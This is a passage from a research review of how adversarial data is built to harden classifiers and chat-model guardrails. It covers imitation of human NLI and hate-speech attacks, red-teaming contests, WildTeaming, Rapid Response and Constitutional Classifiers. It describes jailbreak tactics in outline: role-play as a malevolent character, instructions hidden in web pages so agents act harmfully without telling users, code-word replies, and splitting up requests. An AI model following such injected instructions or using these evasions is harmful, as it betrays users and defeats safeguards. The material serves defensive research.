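3. Give T5 a premise and let it begin a hypothesis. Before each new token, use the small classifier to measure how well the text so far fits the desired label.
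4. Adjust T5's parameters in ten small steps to improve that fit, then let it choose the token.
5. When the hypothesis is finished, restore T5's earlier parameters and move to the next example.

The adjustment in step 4 can also include a term that keeps the text close to the human original. Sinha and colleagues switched this term off for ANLI and, for hate speech, reversed it to push the new text away from the original.

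The small classifier reached only 71% on MultiNLI, and attacks are harder than ordinary examples. The researchers therefore trained it on the same round 1 examples that T5 would later rewrite, so that it had already seen their labels. However, the method mostly recombines phrases it has memorised. For example, it combined a human hypothesis that the population of Nassau County increased from 2010 to 2016 with another that the Crystal Mountain Resort is a tourist destination, producing "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016." It also generated "There are at least several teams in life", which is correctly labelled neutral but unlikely to teach a model much. A full run took about 100 GPU hours.

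### Results on later rounds of ANLI

The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. Each row after the first adds one kind of synthetic data.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and round 1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| + TextFooler on round 1 | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| + BERT-ATTACK on round 1 | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| + Direct imitation of ordinary data | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
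| + Steered imitation of ordinary data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| + Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| + Steered imitation of round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Only imitations of the human attacks raised accuracy to more than a point or so above guessing on all three rounds. Guessing gives 33%, and the starting classifier was at or below that level on rounds 2 and 3. About 4 of the 11 points gained on round 3 only brought the classifier up to guessing, and a classifier that scores below chance can improve that much just by being wrong less consistently. The remaining gain of about 7 points is too large to be luck in a test of 1,200 examples.

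The steered method's lead over direct imitation on round 2 is less certain. The steered method's 43.4% result has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the researchers also trained BERT differently for the two methods. They trained it on round 1 and then on the synthetic attacks for direct imitation, but mixed the two datasets for the steered method.

They also repeated the experiment with both rounds 1 and 2 available for training. Accuracy on round 3 rose from 38.4% to 42.3% with direct imitation and to 42.8% with steering. This gain of about four points is smaller than in the main results but easier to interpret, because the starting classifier was already better than chance on round 3.

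In the same experiment, BERT trained on both human rounds, without synthetic attacks, scored 41.6% on round 2 and 38.4% on round 3. Steered imitation of round 1 alone did slightly better on both, without using any of the 45,460 training examples from round 2, which would have cost up to $45,000 at the early price of about $1.00 each. However, Nie and colleagues got 45.2% on round 2 when they trained BERT on the same two human rounds, so the synthetic attacks may not fully match the real ones.

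It is also unclear what the classifier learned. Nie and colleagues found that the wording of ANLI's hypotheses contains clues to the label. T5 learned which phrasings tend to go with each label, and BERT may have picked up these associations from T5's output. BERT may also simply have benefited from more practice with encyclopedia text. The ordinary data often uses phrases like "a man is", from image captions, while the synthetic data is full of phrases like "film directed by". Having T5 write ordinary hypotheses about the round 1 passages would help separate this effect from that of imitating attacks.

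Sinha and colleagues suggest that repeating a human attack in slightly different contexts helps a model learn the idea behind it. They also checked whether longer training on round 1 itself would do the same. Longer training reached a best accuracy of 40.8% on the round 1 validation set, compared with 42.2% for training on synthetic attacks. This check is weak because the difference is small and accuracy in the synthetic run swung by up to nine points between checkpoints.

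### Results on hate speech

For the second test, Sinha and colleagues used the entries written by Vidgen and colleagues' annotators. They imitated the round 2 entries and treated the round 1 entries as ordinary data, although the annotators had been trying to fool a model in both rounds. The table gives AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random hateful entry as more hateful than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

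| Training data | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| + TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| + BERT-ATTACK | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| + Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| + Steered imitation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Imitation clearly helped on the round it copied. On later rounds, direct imitation brought no gain and steering gained 0.02, about one standard error. The evidence that imitation protects against future attacks therefore comes almost entirely from ANLI.

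The edits that flip an entry's label may have caused some of the trouble, because two versions of an entry often begin with the same words and T5 could easily write the wrong ending. For one harmless entry about a workplace that doesn't cater for people with invisible disabilities, T5 wrote a version beginning "Glad my work doesn't cater for people with invisible disabilities", which the program still recorded as harmless.

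### Why the usual measures of quality failed

Researchers usually judge synthetic attacks by whether their labels are correct, how often they fool the model and how closely they resemble real attacks. None of these measures identified the most useful data for ANLI. Sinha and colleagues rated 100 attacks from each program by hand and measured success only on the correctly labelled ones.

| Synthetic attacks | Correct labels | Fooled BERT trained on round 1 | BERT's round 2 accuracy after training on them |
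|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| Steered imitation | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

Direct imitation produced the least accurate labels. Only 39% were correct, barely better than the roughly one third expected from choosing among the three labels at random. Training on this data still helped, while training on TextFooler's more accurately labelled data did harm.

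One possible reason is that TextFooler's mistakes follow a pattern. It changed "Big Data did not produce any albums in 2007" to "Massive Data did not engender any albums in 2007" and kept the label "entailment". Big Data is a music project, and the new sentence no longer refers to it. A model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn to ignore changes of name. Direct imitation's mistakes look more random and may partly cancel out.

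TextFooler's result may partly reflect a fault in the training run. After training on its attacks, BERT's accuracy fell to 13% on SNLI and 7% on MultiNLI. A model can score that far below chance only if it systematically chooses wrong labels, which could point to such a fault. Yoo and Qi, by contrast, found that training on word substitutions barely changed accuracy on ordinary film reviews. BERT-ATTACK, which also lowered accuracy on rounds 1 and 2, is probably the fairer comparison.

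Sinha and colleagues measured resemblance with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. TextFooler's output resembled the human attacks of round 2 more closely than the output of direct imitation did, which is unsurprising because TextFooler changes only a few words of a human sentence.

The researchers also found no statistically significant correlation between any of the measures and later accuracy. However, the significance levels they report match a comparison of only three datasets for label accuracy and four for success on the later rounds, so even a strong relationship could have gone undetected. These results show that a high score on one measure doesn't guarantee useful data, but the measures could be relevant. Sinha and colleagues still consider fewer wrong labels a sensible goal when improving a single method, and SynQA's results improved when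 its researchers corrected labels by vote.

### How many human examples the imitator needs

Sinha and colleagues trained the direct imitation generator on smaller and smaller samples of round 1. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent after training on the generator's output.

| Human examples given to the generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic attacks | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
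| 100 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| 500 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| 1,024 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| 2,048 | 43.2 | 33.2 | 36.5 |
| 4,096 | 43.3 | 37.8 | 37.1 |
| 8,192 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| All 16,946 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.1 |

When the generator was trained on 100 human-written examples, its synthetic attacks lowered the classifier's accuracy on every round. With 500 examples, accuracy improved only on round 3, where it was still no better than guessing. About 1,000 examples were enough to improve accuracy on rounds 2 and 3, but accuracy on round 1 stayed below its starting level until the generator had about 8,000. Accuracy on round 2 dipped at 2,048 examples, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

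Only the generator trained on a reduced sample. The classifier had already trained on all 16,946 examples from round 1. A project with only 1,000 examples would start from a weaker classifier, so these results don't mean that it could stop collecting there.

Sinha and colleagues call all of these examples adversarial, but only about 1,500 were verified attacks. A random sample of 1,024 would contain about 90 verified attacks, so the generator was mostly imitating failed attempts. These were apparently still useful, as they were in the question answering experiments.

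The number of synthetic attacks complicates the comparison. The paper gives it as 10,000 for every sample size, but this can't be right for the full sample. In a separate experiment, the full sample produced the same scores with 850,000 synthetic attacks, but only 41.8%, 32.3% and 36.3% with 10,000. If the smaller samples did use 10,000, a generator trained on 1,024 human examples did about as well as one trained on all of them, and most of the full sample's apparent advantage came from generating more attacks.

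In that separate experiment, accuracy rose with the number of synthetic attacks up to 850,000, or about 50 for each human example. With 1.6 million attacks, it fell to 43.9%, 37.9% and 38.7%. Sinha and colleagues call this inconclusive, because BERT usually reached its best accuracy after seeing only about 30% of the larger sets.

Far fewer sentences can be enough to reduce a single known weakness. Achard (2024), in *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details*, found that a small ELECTRA model often missed contradictions between sentences that shared many words. For example, it missed the contradiction between a worker being on top of a restaurant and being in it. Achard wrote 100 such contradictions for training and another 100 for testing. After training on the first 100 and 200 ordinary examples, the model's accuracy on the test contradictions rose from 62% to 75%,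 while its SNLI accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.9%. Achard wrote both sets using the same tricks, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle anyone else's attacks.

### What the protection cost

BERT became worse at ordinary NLI with each stage of training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | ANLI round 1 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 21 | 90 | 86 |
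| + Round 1 | 44 | 82 | 77 |
| + Round 1 and direct imitation | 48 | 74 | 69 |
| + Round 1 and steered imitation | 51 | 75 | 66 |

The steered attacks raised accuracy on round 2 by 11 points and lowered it on MultiNLI by 11. On these figures, overall accuracy would rise only if more than half of the model's inputs were attacks like those in round 2.

Much of this loss may be avoidable. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary data first and only on attacks in the later stages. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary data and round 1 together, its MultiNLI accuracy fell by less than half a point. Mixing ordinary data with the synthetic attacks might work equally well, but it could reduce the gain in robustness.

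Sinha and colleagues did not have people attack the new classifier. The writers of ANLI's later rounds were trying to fool RoBERTa models and did not adapt their sentences to the newly trained BERT model. Real attackers would look for weaknesses that the imitated attacks had missed. The researchers acknowledge this and leave new rounds of human attacks to future work. The evidence for SynQA is stronger on this point because it includes a trial with new attackers.

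### Classifiers with only a handful of examples

A developer may not have even 1,000 examples when a new slur or type of abuse appears. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) assumed that a developer has just five examples of a new rule being broken. Sinha and Balashankar worked on both projects, but this team avoided generating text because they considered it too resource-intensive for a classifier that needs frequent updates.

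Instead, the researchers searched the training data for existing rules and borrowed the 100 examples most similar to the five new ones. They then used all 105 to adapt PaLM, a language model with 62 billion parameters. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only about 50,000 numbers that go in front of its input. They tried this on moral judgements about everyday actions and on toxic comments, treating each of five rules in turn as the new one. These are the averages:

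| Examples used for the new rule | Moral judgements (F1) | Toxic comments (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 0.73 |
| Five | 23.4 | 0.77 |
| Five, plus 100 random old ones | 24.2 | – |
| Five, plus 100 similar old ones | 37.4 | 0.89 |

The improvement came from choosing similar examples, and even a simple count of shared words worked well for finding them. The tests used ordinary examples, though, so they don't show that the classifier would resist someone trying to fool it. Some of the "new" rules also overlapped heavily with old ones, such as those for toxic and obscene comments. Borrowing will probably help less with a kind of attack unlike anything in the old data.

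In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), again including Sinha and Balashankar, tested whether programs could find new types of attack. They argue that methods like direct imitation reword the human examples without producing new types. They did not test those methods, but they found the same weakness in the ones they did test.

The researchers gave each method 25 toxic comments that excluded one of five types, such as threats or attacks on a group's identity. The method had to write comments of the missing type that Perspective would classify as harmless. One method replaced words with synonyms, and another, Polyjuice, used GPT-2 to rewrite the comment. The researchers' own method, Discover-Adapt, prompted a large language model to list types of toxicity and then rewrite each comment to fit one of them. The table averages the results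 over the five types.

| Method | Fooled Perspective | Missing type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 14.4% | 20.4% | 0.4% |
| Polyjuice | 44.3% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Discover-Adapt | 26.7% | 18.0% | 3.2% |

No method did both more than about 5% of the time for any type. In one success, Discover-Adapt turned "Pathetic. I suppose you prefer Hitler too." into a comment accusing the reader of wanting women back in the kitchen.

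These percentages are rough. A language model classified the comments by type, and its labels matched human labels only 76% to 86% of the time. Swapping synonyms is unlikely to create a new type of abuse in a fifth of comments, so misclassification probably accounts for some of that figure. The success rates are also valid only if every rewritten comment was still toxic. That is doubtful for outputs such as "This is insane, lock up Maryland instead!", so the share of valid attacks of a new type may be lower still.

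Developers of guardrails, models that screen a chat model's inputs or outputs, face the same shortage. *Fence* (2026) reports that human-labelled guardrail data often contains too few adversarial examples. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) starts with human-prepared examples and expands them by machine. A generator then learns to write harder cases against the guardrail. *BARRED* (2026) reduces the human contribution to a written policy and a few unlabelled examples, and names lack of variety and wrong labels as the main obstacles.

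## Chat models and the expansion of a few observed attacks into many

A chat model fails when it gives a harmful reply, and people often disagree about which replies are harmful. A classifier's failures are easier to judge, because a checker can usually tell from reading one sentence whether the label is wrong. Attackers also have more freedom with a chat model. TextFooler needs a labelled sentence to alter, and Sinha and colleagues' generator needed a premise to write about, but someone attacking a chat model can start without any existing text and spread the attack over several messages. Developers therefore train the model to reply safely to attacks, or train a separate filter to block them.

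People have written millions of attacks on chat models, but very few work on the most robust models. Two methods from 2024, WildTeaming and Rapid Response, are meant to get more protection from each known attack.

### Attacks from 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks collected from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to get harmful replies from an assistant. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one.

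Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices to predict which of two replies people would find less harmful, then used its scores in two defences. In rejection sampling, the assistant writes 16 replies and shows only those with the best scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the assistant so that its replies score well.

Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. They rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, so each success cost about $4.30 to $5.40 before checking. Checking was difficult. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their ratings and the attacker's had a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49. Some conversations also needed an expert, because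 a crowdworker can't tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work.

The researchers compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. By the preference model's scores, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling also protected models well, though partly by making them evasive. Giving a model 14 examples of good conversations made little difference. The RLHF trend is less certain than it looks, because these models had been trained to do well on the same score, and the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

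The collection of 39,000 attacks still had obvious gaps. Some workers filled in the same template repeatedly, as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators had done. None of the workers tried to get harmful computer code, although the models could write code. In informal tests, the researchers found that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked, an attack missing from the collection.

### Games and competitions

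Later projects have attracted far more people by turning attacks into a contest. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a game in which players try to get a password out of a chat model. More than a million players have submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Entering the right password proves that the attack worked, so nobody has to check it. This brings *v* close to zero in the earlier cost formula.

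The security company Gray Swan runs competitions with cash prizes, in which contestants mostly attack agents, chat models that can use tools, for example to send an email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes and 22 target models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with $40,000 in prizes and 13 models, in which contestants hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, helped analyse the results.

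Three other collections show how the numbers vary with the set-up. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses a game in which players defended chat models with prompts and attacked one another's defences. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 30 security challenges on the Crucible platform. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), researchers hired seven expert attackers through a specialist company.

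| Collection | Attackers | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | about 35% |
| *What Victims Take Away* | 3,244 | 415,644 | 7.9% |
| *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* | 1,674 | 214,271 | 2.0% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 3.4% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| *Render Before Reading* | 7 | 2,894 | 13.3% |

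These percentages don't measure how much models have improved, because the projects count differently. The 35% is the workers' own rating of whole conversations, while the experts' 13.3% includes any attack that worked on at least one of several models.

The seven experts cost about $20,000 for 144 hours, or roughly $52 and 22 minutes per successful attack. Prize money per success was much lower in the competitions, at about $2.80 in the 2025 contest and $4.60 in the later one, but prizes don't pay for everyone's time, and most successes were against weaker models. In the later contest, 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, yielding nearly 1,700 attacks, compared with 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or about 60 attacks.

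Models still differ in how often attacks on them succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 challenge, 11.4% of attempts succeeded against the easiest model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 0.3% against the hardest, GPT-6.1 Terra. At 0.3%, one success takes more than 300 attempts on average.

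Attacks on less protected behaviour take less persistence. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants tried to get a chat model to produce harmful replies in sessions of up to 45 minutes. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, or about once every 17 minutes. The average attack still took nearly seven turns, and participants rated effort higher than any other part of their workload.

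### How few people the successes come from

About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the top 50 of 464 people accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes. If the same 50 people led both counts, their attempts worked about as often as everyone else's, and they had more successes because they made more attempts. The Crucible results also suggest that persistence matters, since only 2% of attempts succeeded but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

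Skill also matters. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in three or more scenarios, and in four of the groups a single person had written every attack. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In one set of figures published by Gray Swan, covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 people had any success.

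Attacks also differ in how many models they work on. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the contest. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, almost never worked on Opus. A collection can therefore contain thousands of successful attacks but only a few dozen that expose a weakness in the strongest model.

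The number of people who can write those few attacks may be shrinking. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the company's first contest, in 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, says that models have since become much more robust and that attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people still belong to the company's online community, but keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes, and added training for beginners.

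### Recombining tactics from real conversations

Many people try to get round a chat model's rules without anyone paying them to. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) takes their prompts from public chat logs and breaks them down into tactics, such as a particular kind of framing or formatting. A language model then combines these tactics in new ways:

1. From two large collections of chatbot conversations, the researchers took those that a moderation program had flagged. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful reply from a model with light safety training, which left 16,850.
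2. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand.
3. GPT-4 read every prompt, separated the underlying request from its disguise, and listed the tactics, including any not among the 35. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by meaning.
4. Language models rewrote direct harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Two filters removed results that had drifted off the subject or were no longer harmful.

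Using GPT-4, the researchers counted an average of 6.3 tactics per prompt in real users' chat logs, compared with 1.8 in a sample from the public dataset HH-RLHF, which includes Ganguli and colleagues' attacks. The comparison favours the chat logs because the researchers had already selected prompts from the logs that got past a model.

The resulting training set, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with replies. It contains 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 50,050 direct ones, each paired with a refusal. The rest are 78,706 harmless prompts that use the same tactics around an innocent request and 50,050 harmless direct questions that sound dangerous. The harmless prompts serve the same purpose as the label-flipping edits in Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech data, and stop the model from treating the style of an attack as proof of harm.

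The researchers mixed 200,000 of these examples with 300,000 ordinary ones and trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares it with models trained on other safety data. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Safety data added | New WildTeaming attacks that worked | Outside jailbreaks that worked | Direct harmful requests that worked | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
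|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 66.0 | 59.1 | 0.8 |
| Older public data | 67.7 | 27.3 | 66.0 | 0.4 |
| WildJailbreak, all four parts | 1.7 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 54.4 |
| Direct prompts only | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Disguised prompts only | 2.5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 2.8 |

The full set protected the model almost completely against new attacks made by the same method. It gave weaker but still substantial protection against outside jailbreak templates written by people. It protected against these templates better than the older public data did, even though that data included jailbreaks from the same outside collection. Some of the tactics in these templates were probably already familiar to the model, since people share such templates online and some users in the chat logs had presumably tried them.

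Trained without the harmless prompts, the model refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, compared with 1.6% after training on all four parts. It was also easier to break with the outside jailbreaks. One explanation is that a model trained only on harmful disguised prompts can learn to recognise the generated style rather than the request itself, so attacks in a different style get through.

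On XSTest, a separate set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose only slightly, from 8.4% without safety data to 8.8% with the full set. The model also kept its general ability, scoring higher on one test of conversation and slightly lower on another.

Quantity mattered more here than it had for SynQA. Training on 2,000 examples helped noticeably, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary ones, before more than 95% of the model's responses were satisfactory. A chat model has to learn to refuse many kinds of request in many disguises, so new examples may keep adding useful variation for longer.

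### A thousand variants of one attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the assumption that some attacks will always succeed. Instead of trying to prevent every one in advance, they wait for a new kind of attack to appear and block similar ones as quickly as possible. Their system puts a guardrail model, or guard, in front of a chat model to screen each prompt. The best of the five versions they tested works like this:

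1. A monitor finds a successful attack after the chat model has replied.
2. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarises the strategy and writes similar attacks that ask for other harmful things. It makes 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The developers retrain the guard on the observed attack, the generated ones and ordinary user prompts.
4. They adjust the guard's threshold so that it blocks about as many ordinary prompts as before.

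The researchers tested this on six attack strategies and three chat models. With one observed example of each strategy, the retrained guard reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of altered versions, which it had not seen, by 93.6%. An altered version might use a longer prompt or a different code to disguise the request.

Generating variants accounted for much of this gain. When the researchers repeated the single observed example instead, an average of 12% of attacks still worked across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they made 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy. A more capable generator also helped the guard, though less consistently. The other defences benefited less. For example, search patterns written by a language model blocked repeats of a known attack well but were much worse against altered versions.

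Six examples are far fewer than the roughly 1,000 that Sinha and colleagues' T5 generator needed, but the two tasks are hardly comparable. A 70-billion-parameter model can already imitate a strategy from one example, whereas T5 had to learn how from the data.

The observed examples came from attack programs, not from people typing into a chat window. People had devised the strategies, and some of the programs used human-written templates, but a program applied each strategy consistently. Real attackers would probably vary more, so a single human example might represent its strategy less well than a single example did in this test.

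The retrained guard showed a small increase in wrongly refused requests, and some of the other defences showed a larger one. But the test used ordinary prompts from WildChat, one of the collections of real conversations that WildTeaming used, and the guard had also trained on WildChat prompts, which the researchers note probably helped it. They had also chosen prompts that moderation programs classified as appropriate. The test included nothing like WildTeaming's harmless disguised prompts, so it could have missed the failure that training on harmful prompts alone had caused in WildTeaming.

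### Variants and new kinds of attack

Peng and colleagues show that expansion protects a model against variants of strategies it has seen, but they don't test it against a new strategy. A direct test would train the guard on five of the six strategies and attack it with the sixth. WildTeaming's result on outside jailbreaks comes closer to such a test, but those jailbreaks may share tactics with the training data. People attacked the retrained system in the SynQA work, but not in either of these studies.

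New kinds of attack may remain the harder problem. A program that recombines 5,688 clusters of tactics can produce an enormous number of combinations, and some will be unlike anything a person has written. But the program can't include a tactic that nobody has used unless the language model adds one by accident. Lal and colleagues asked programs for new types of toxic comment and found that the programs rarely produced one that also fooled the classifier.

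Still, protection against variants is worth having, because people reuse attacks too. *What Victims Take Away* notes that players often modified an attack instead of copying it. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, a guard that recognised variants could have blocked the largest group of 63 attacks after seeing one of them. Their author would then have needed a different idea, which is much harder than changing a few words.

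Variants of attacks that beat only weak models would mostly teach a strong model to resist what it already resists. The few dozen attacks that beat the strongest model are a better starting point for expansion, since they also work on most other models. Nobody appears to have tested this by training on both kinds, and it may not hold, because the old BiDAF attacks proved useful in question answering.

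Later systems try to shorten the time between a new attack and a retrained filter. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) detects prompts that look unlike its training data and updates the filter on them. It reached its best protection after a median of two update steps, though some attacks took up to 38. Learning new attacks did not lower its median F1 on familiar prompts, which stayed at 85%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly released jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to the reference material it uses to judge prompts, so one developer can benefit from attacks that people have written for another.

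Each of these methods can fail to notice an attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that AdaptiveGuard never learns from harmful prompts that look like normal traffic, because they don't trigger an update, and that systems which store past attacks and look them up later cope poorly with variants. The paper's own guardrail finds failures in a deployed product's live traffic, and people are asked to confirm only a small part of them. New attacks therefore come from users, as in WildTeaming, and the human work is reduced to checking.

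Such a filter can't learn from a new kind of attack until one has succeeded, a limit Peng and colleagues accept. Their approach suits cases where one harmful reply does little damage and an attacker needs many of them, but the retrained filter would come too late if a single reply could cause a catastrophe.

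## Chat models and attacks generated from written rules or by a trained attacker

Rapid Response needs at least one successful attack before it can retrain its filter. Two other approaches need almost no attack sentences from people. Developers can write down which content to block and have a language model generate examples of it, or they can train a model to attack by rewarding it whenever the target fails. Anthropic and OpenAI have used these methods on their own chat models, and people now mainly test the finished defence.

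### Training a filter from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that make a chat model answer nearly every harmful question in some field. They were mainly concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In early experiments, they trained a chat model on successful attacks, but the protection did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They therefore trained two separate classifiers, one to screen users' requests and one to screen the model's replies.

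The "constitution" is a set of rules in plain English. It lists forbidden topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones close to them, such as explaining school chemistry. The researchers turned it into training data as follows:

1. A language model that had not learned to refuse wrote requests covering the topics on both lists, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
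2. Programs translated, paraphrased and disguised this text in known ways, alone and in combination.
3. A model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks based on them.
4. The researchers added harmless text collected from contractors and trained the classifiers on the whole set.

Text generated to fit a rule comes with a label, much as SynQA's questions came with answers because its program chose each answer before writing the question. Human attackers still contributed indirectly, since they had invented many of the known techniques, but a description of one technique could now be used to generate any number of examples.

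The reply classifier has to work while the chat model is still writing, so that it can stop a harmful reply partway through. Its training minimises

L = λ × L_text + Σₖ L_class(y, pₖ)

Here y is the label of the whole reply and pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after the first k tokens, of the probability that the reply is harmful. L_class is the loss on that estimate, and L_text is the loss for predicting the next token, which helps preserve what the classifier has learned about language. During training, the researchers gradually replaced pₖ with the highest estimate up to that token, because the system can't reverse a decision to stop a reply.

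### Paid attackers against the prototype

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if a language model judged that it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

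The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. Anthropic paid them $95,000, or about $20 per hour. Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers. Some attackers obtained very long replies that earned points through sheer volume, and others reworded a question until it seemed innocent. As with ANLI, a high score did not prove that an attack was valid.

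The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chat model, which is too much for any product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, where harmless requests most resemble forbidden ones. In an automated test, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 86% to 4.4%. However, the people in the reward programme had attacked only the prototype, so their failure to break it is little evidence that the practical version is robust.

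### A successor that costs less to run

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing did find four universal jailbreaks against the earlier design. The attackers estimated that each took an average of 27 hours. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. Others made the chat model reply in code words, which appeared harmless to a classifier that checked the reply without the request.

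The new system still learns from generated examples, but one classifier now reads each reply together with the request. This made the system harder to fool, but it took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce the compute, the researchers added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the chat model already computes as it writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, and the system averages the two scores.

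The table shows the design at each of its four stages. A serious jailbreak is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions, of which there were usually eight.

| System | Human attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
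| Reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks, but there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, and the systems guarded different chat models.

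According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% less than the first generation's 0.38% from 2025. The reduction is only about a third relative to the earlier design as tested in the table.

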